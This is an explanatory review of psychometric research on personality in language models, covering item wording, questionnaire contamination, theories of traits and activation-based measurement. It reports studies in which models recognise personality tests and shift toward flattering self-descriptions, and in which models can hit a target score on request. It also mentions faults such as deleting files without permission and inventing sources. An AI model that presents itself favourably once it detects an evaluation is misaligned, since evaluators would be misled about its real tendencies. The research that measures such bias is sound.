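Arias and colleagues repeated the first study with 610 people and asked whether they had given "gavagai" a meaning. About 81% had, so they could answer eight nearly identical items consistently. In a second study, 548 people rated themselves on invented adjectives such as "cethonit". A one-factor model fitted almost perfectly, but the respondents fell into three groups rather than differing by degree on any trait: some kept to the midpoint, some disagreed with everything, and some answered more or less at random.

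The work on response bias shows that language models also have response styles. Their answers can also be consistent with one another without the trait because of the meaning of the words, familiarity with the questionnaire, or a tendency to choose flattering answers.

### Items that mean similar things

A model that understands English will give compatible answers to "I am the life of the party" and an item about chatting with many guests, even if it has no disposition toward parties. This is because the first statement is seldom true of anyone unless the second is too. The same concern applies to people. *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) notes that similar statements may draw similar answers even if their scales measure different things.

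Researchers can estimate how well the wording of items alone predicts the answers. A sentence-embedding model converts each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers then check whether people give more similar answers to items with more similar embeddings.

Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, compared how similar the items of a 50-item Big Five questionnaire are in meaning with how similarly 874,434 people answered them. Across pairs of items, the two measures correlated at 0.46, so similarity in meaning explained about 21% of the variance. In earlier studies they review, it explained 47% to 79% of the variance in the correlations between items in surveys about organisations, but the same methods explained almost nothing for a Big Five inventory. An embedding model trained specifically to predict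 such correlations did better, with predictions that correlated with the observed values at 0.59 for single items and 0.84 for whole scales.

Researchers can even run a factor analysis on the similarities themselves, without any respondents. Yanitski and Westbury got five factors from the wording of the 50 items, although six had equal statistical support. Their match with the factors in people's answers ranged from 0.92 for openness to 0.52 for agreeableness, where 1 means an identical pattern. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, report that embeddings recover the dimensions of human values as well as human data do. A recognisable factor structure in a model's answers could therefore come from the questionnaire's text.

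Word meaning can carry a difference between respondents from one item to the others, but it cannot create that difference. If a biography mentions a love of parties, a competent reader can infer high ratings on a dozen items about enjoying company. The differences in scores then come from the biographies, and the ratings agree because the model understands the items.

This takes more than noticing that two statements have the same topic. In the embeddings of the 50-item questionnaire, opposite statements about one trait were about as similar (0.58) as statements about different traits (0.57). A system that rated similar statements alike would therefore do badly on a scale with many reverse-keyed items. GPT-4o's high alphas on nearly balanced scales are good evidence that it can identify which statements contradict each other, but that is still a language skill.

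If a language model's answers link items that go together in people but not in language, similar wording is an unlikely explanation, but the link could still reflect knowledge about people rather than a trait. Yanitski and Westbury describe a study of 145 psychiatric symptoms in which insomnia and physical complaints formed one factor in people's answers but not in the wording, perhaps because the symptoms have common bodily causes. A model whose answers showed the same link may have read that poor sleepers often have aches.

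### Familiar questionnaires

A model may also have seen the questionnaire, its scoring key and studies that used it. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four well-known questionnaires about personality, values, moral views and dark traits. They measured three kinds of knowledge:

- The items: can the model reproduce an item from its number, or fill in a missing keyword?
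- The scoring: can it tell which trait an item measures and how many points each answer earns?
- Control: can it choose the answer that produces a given score?

Models matched items to traits with an average F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.94, while guessing among five traits would give 0.2. GPT-5 filled in 79% of the missing keywords, compared with an average of 39%. When told to aim for a particular score, GPT-5 missed by an average of 0.10 points, while random answers would miss by about 1.7 to 2.2.

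Han, Song and colleagues interpret all of this as contamination, but some of the tests mainly measure comprehension. Anyone who knows what "extraversion" means can assign "is talkative" to it without having seen the questionnaire. When the models tried to reproduce whole items, their attempts were on average no more similar to the originals than a short definition of the trait was (0.31 and 0.32). The missing-keyword test gives better evidence of memory, because "I see myself as someone who is ..." has hundreds of sensible endings, although some items are easy to guess from context.

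A model doesn't seem to need to know the official scoring to hit a target score. Llama 3.1 405B did no better than chance at stating how many points each answer earns, but it missed its targets by only 0.60 points.

Familiarity with the test items could still raise alpha. A model playing an outgoing persona, if it recognises the extraversion items, can give the high-scoring answer to each one, including those that are reverse-keyed. The study shows that advanced models can do this on request, but not that they do it unprompted.

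Contreras's scales consisted entirely of new items, which removed any advantage from having seen old ones, and still had alphas above 0.90. A high alpha therefore does not require memorisation, although memorisation may contribute to it in studies that use the BFI, one of the two questionnaires with the strongest signs of contamination.

### Flattering answers

A respondent with a social desirability bias chooses answers that make a good impression. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) found this bias in every model it tested, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. Each model answered a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, with a fresh conversation for each batch.

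When the batches grew from one item to 20, GPT-4's extraversion score rose from 3.00 to 3.74 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Averaged over the five traits, its scores moved 0.82 points toward the desirable end, or 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. Salecha and colleagues suggest that more items made it easier for the model to recognise a personality test. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised the test over 90% of the time.

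Larger batches also let a model see more of its own answers, which could itself have pushed the scores in one direction. But when GPT-4 saw only one item, telling it that it was taking a Big Five test had about the same effect as giving it five items at once, which supports the explanation that the model recognized the test. Paraphrasing the items made little difference, so the bias did not depend on remembering their exact wording.

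Reverse keying is much less useful against flattery than against response bias. Someone who wants to look agreeable accepts "I make people feel at ease" and rejects "I insult people". After the second item's score is flipped, both answers indicate high agreeableness. When Salecha and colleagues reworded every item in the reverse direction, GPT-4's shift toward flattering answers fell from 1.22 to 0.54 human standard deviations.

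The effect on alpha depends on whether respondents flatter themselves to different degrees. If they all add the same amount to their scores, the average rises and alpha stays the same. Suppose instead that respondents are equally agreeable but differ in how much they flatter themselves, and that this tendency and the noise in each item both have a variance of 1. On a ten-item scale with five reverse-keyed items, flattery moves all ten scores in the same direction once the reverse-keyed answers are flipped. The total has a variance of 110, the item variances add up to 20, and alpha is 0.91. Response bias of the same size gave an alpha of −1.11 on such a scale.

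Models differ in this respect. When the batches grew from one item to ten, Llama 2's scores moved by 0.18 human standard deviations and GPT-4's by 1.06. Social desirability is also part of the dominant component that *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* found in 50 models' scores. Of six rated properties of the items, desirability was most strongly related to the component when the others were held constant, ahead of references to inner experience. Even models from one company could be far apart on this component. GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, at the extreme desirable end, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.42.

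A different answer format can reduce the problem. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, paired statements about different traits that were about equally desirable. The respondent picks the statement that fits better, and neither choice is clearly more flattering. Nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families each played 50 personas with known trait levels, answering once honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression.

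The instruction shifted scores significantly toward the desirable end in all 45 combinations of model and trait with ordinary ratings, but in only four with matched pairs. The paired format was usually somewhat worse at recovering the personas' assigned levels, though most average correlations were still at least 0.50. Part of that loss may come from having 30 comparisons instead of 60 ratings.

These shifts show how easily a model can improve its image when told to, but they don't measure how favorably it describes itself by default. Models may present themselves selectively even without such an instruction. Ye and colleagues cite work in which models avoided less desirable values, such as hedonism, in direct self-reports but revealed them in response to indirect prompts.

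### What "has a trait" could mean

Even with perfect data, people could disagree about whether a model has a trait, because psychologists understand traits in different ways. For example, people could disagree about whether a model that consistently plays an anxious widower has the trait of anxiety.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, take the realist view that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. The obvious cause of the widower's anxious answers is the description in the prompt, since a different description would produce different answers. The description may put the model into an internal state that also makes it write anxiously in other tasks. If so, one could reasonably say that the model has the trait while the prompt is there. But the anxiety would belong to the combination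 of model and prompt, and it would disappear if the description were removed.

The same three psychologists explained in an earlier paper, *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), why a well-fitting statistical model cannot prove that a trait exists. If people toss coins and a researcher records the tosses as answers to test items, the data perfectly fit the Rasch model, a standard model in psychological testing, even though no ability makes some people better at getting heads.

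They also argue that a factor found by comparing people explains differences between people, not how any one person produces an answer. Research on intelligence may support the claim that Einstein outscored John because Einstein was more intelligent. It does not show that a quantity called intelligence was at work in Einstein's head, because the structure of differences between people need not match the processes within each person. Similarly, an extraversion factor across 50 language models might explain why one scores higher than another, but it would not show how either model arrives at its ratings.

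An older view puts less weight on causes. As Yanitski and Westbury explain, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the lawful relations between it and behaviour, observations and other constructs. On this view, the widower is anxious if his scores relate to other things as anxiety should, such as asking for reassurance or expecting bad news from a doctor. A high alpha reflects only how the items on one scale relate to each other.

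Personas have reproduced some parts of the human network but not others. For example, GPT-4 tended to give its more extraverted characters higher psychopathy scores. Sühr and colleagues point out that a network for language models might look completely different from the human one. A model could then have predictable attributes that would be misleading to call by human names.

On the least demanding view, a trait is a useful summary of output. The widower is anxious in the sense that he gives anxious answers, whatever produces them. Alpha is quite direct evidence of a trait in this sense, at least for similar items and prompts. Borsboom and colleagues object that if a trait is just a score, every set of items defines its own trait, and it makes no sense to say that the IPIP-NEO and the BFI both measure extraversion. A developer who only wants to predict how a character will talk may not mind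 this, but would still have to check the predictions.

### The defence of "synthetic" personality

Serapio-García and colleagues mainly conclude that personality measurements in the outputs of some models are reliable and valid under specific prompting configurations. They consistently call this personality "synthetic" and do not claim that language models have personalities as people do. Their conclusion is close to the summary view, with some support from the wider network of related questionnaires. Most objections to inferring a trait from alpha therefore do not apply to it.

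The claim is also useful. A company building a patient tutor needs to know whether the character stays patient across many kinds of questions, and it can find out without deciding whether the model feels patience. Okada and colleagues are equally cautious, interpreting scores as response tendencies under standardized prompts rather than as evidence of human-like inner dispositions.

In the same preprint, Serapio-García and colleagues describe synthetic traits as "embedded in these models" and hope that psychometrics can quantify latent traits that predict behaviour in many tasks. These stronger statements require evidence that a trait remains when the persona changes or disappears, and that it affects behaviour. Their 1,250 profiles cannot show that a trait remains, because every profile includes a biography. The social media posts they analysed are some evidence that traits affect behaviour,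 but only for personalities that the prompt had assigned.

### Dispositions a questionnaire can miss

A low alpha on a human questionnaire is equally weak evidence that a model has no dispositions. For example, a model that refuses every request to write malware has a strong and important disposition, but its answers to ten items about refusing would not vary from run to run, so alpha would be undefined.

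The items may also be unsuitable for the respondent. Sühr and colleagues conclude from their poor factor results that human personality tests do not measure human personality in language models, but they leave open whether the models have some real latent trait of their own. The rating format may also fail to capture a tendency that appears elsewhere. In the study of authoritarian attitudes, for example, open answers seemed to predict political writing better than ratings did.

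Some useful scores need not be internally consistent. Borsboom and colleagues give the example of socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise increases a person's status, whereas extraversion supposedly causes a person's answers to a questionnaire. The components of socioeconomic status therefore need not correlate.

A safety team could build the same kind of index from how often a model deletes files without permission, reveals confidential data and invents sources. If these faults were unrelated across models, alpha would be near zero, but the total would still be a reasonable count of problems, and each fault could be a stable property of a particular model.

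### Measuring traits from internal activations

Researchers who have access to a model's internals can look for a trait without using its ratings. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, developed a method based on activations, the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes text. For extraversion, it works roughly as follows:

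1. Prompt the model to answer a set of questions in an outgoing way, then in a reserved way, and then neutrally. Average the activations for each condition.
2. Draw a line in the space of activations from the reserved average to the outgoing one.
3. Find the point on this line closest to the neutral average. Its position is 0 at the reserved end and 1 at the outgoing end.
4. Have another language model rate the outgoing and reserved answers from 0 to 100, and use the position to interpolate between the two average ratings.

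score = reserved rating + position × (outgoing rating − reserved rating)

If the reserved answers get an average rating of 10 and the outgoing ones 90, a neutral position of 0.4 gives a score of 10 + 0.4 × 80 = 42.

Ma and colleagues tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and compared the method with two questionnaires and with judged open answers. They ran each method with ten versions of its questions. The table gives the extraversion scores of Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale from 0 to 100.

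| Method | Average score | Standard deviation across versions |
|---|---|---|
| 50-item questionnaire | 47.5 | 10.5 |
| 120-item questionnaire | 66.7 | 12.8 |
| Judged open answers | 58.8 | 15.3 |
| Activations | 42.9 | 2.5 |

The activation score was by far the steadiest. It was also the steadiest for the other traits and models, though sometimes by a tiny margin. But the averages range from 43 to 67, and stability does not show which is right.

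The method also has some of the weaknesses it was meant to avoid. The model portrays an outgoing and a reserved assistant on request, and the score describes where its neutral state lies along the line between those two portrayals. A judge's preferences can shift both ends of the line. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that the lines for different traits can be correlated and that the neutral state may not lie near the line.

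Agreement between the activation measure and a questionnaire would still be valuable, because these methods have less in common than two questionnaires do. A tendency to pick high numbers cannot affect the neutral position on the line. Suppose that, across several dozen models without personas, questionnaire extraversion correlated clearly with the activation measure of extraversion and much less with the activation measures of other traits. Response bias would be a poor explanation for those questionnaire scores.

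The same result would be less informative if the model were given personas, because a description of an outgoing person would probably change both the activations and the ratings. The result also would not rule out the influence of word meaning, because a model could use one internal representation of outgoing language both to rate statements about parties and to write cheerful replies.

Experiments that change a model's activations could provide stronger evidence of a trait. Borsboom and colleagues contrast intelligence with height, which we can alter in one person. Someone wearing platform shoes can reach a higher shelf, just as a taller person could. Psychologists have no comparable way to alter a person's extraversion, but researchers can strengthen or weaken a feature inside a language model. Zhang, Wang and Su found that doing so changed one small model's choices. A realist would still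 need to know whether natural differences in such a feature explain why unaltered models answer and act differently.
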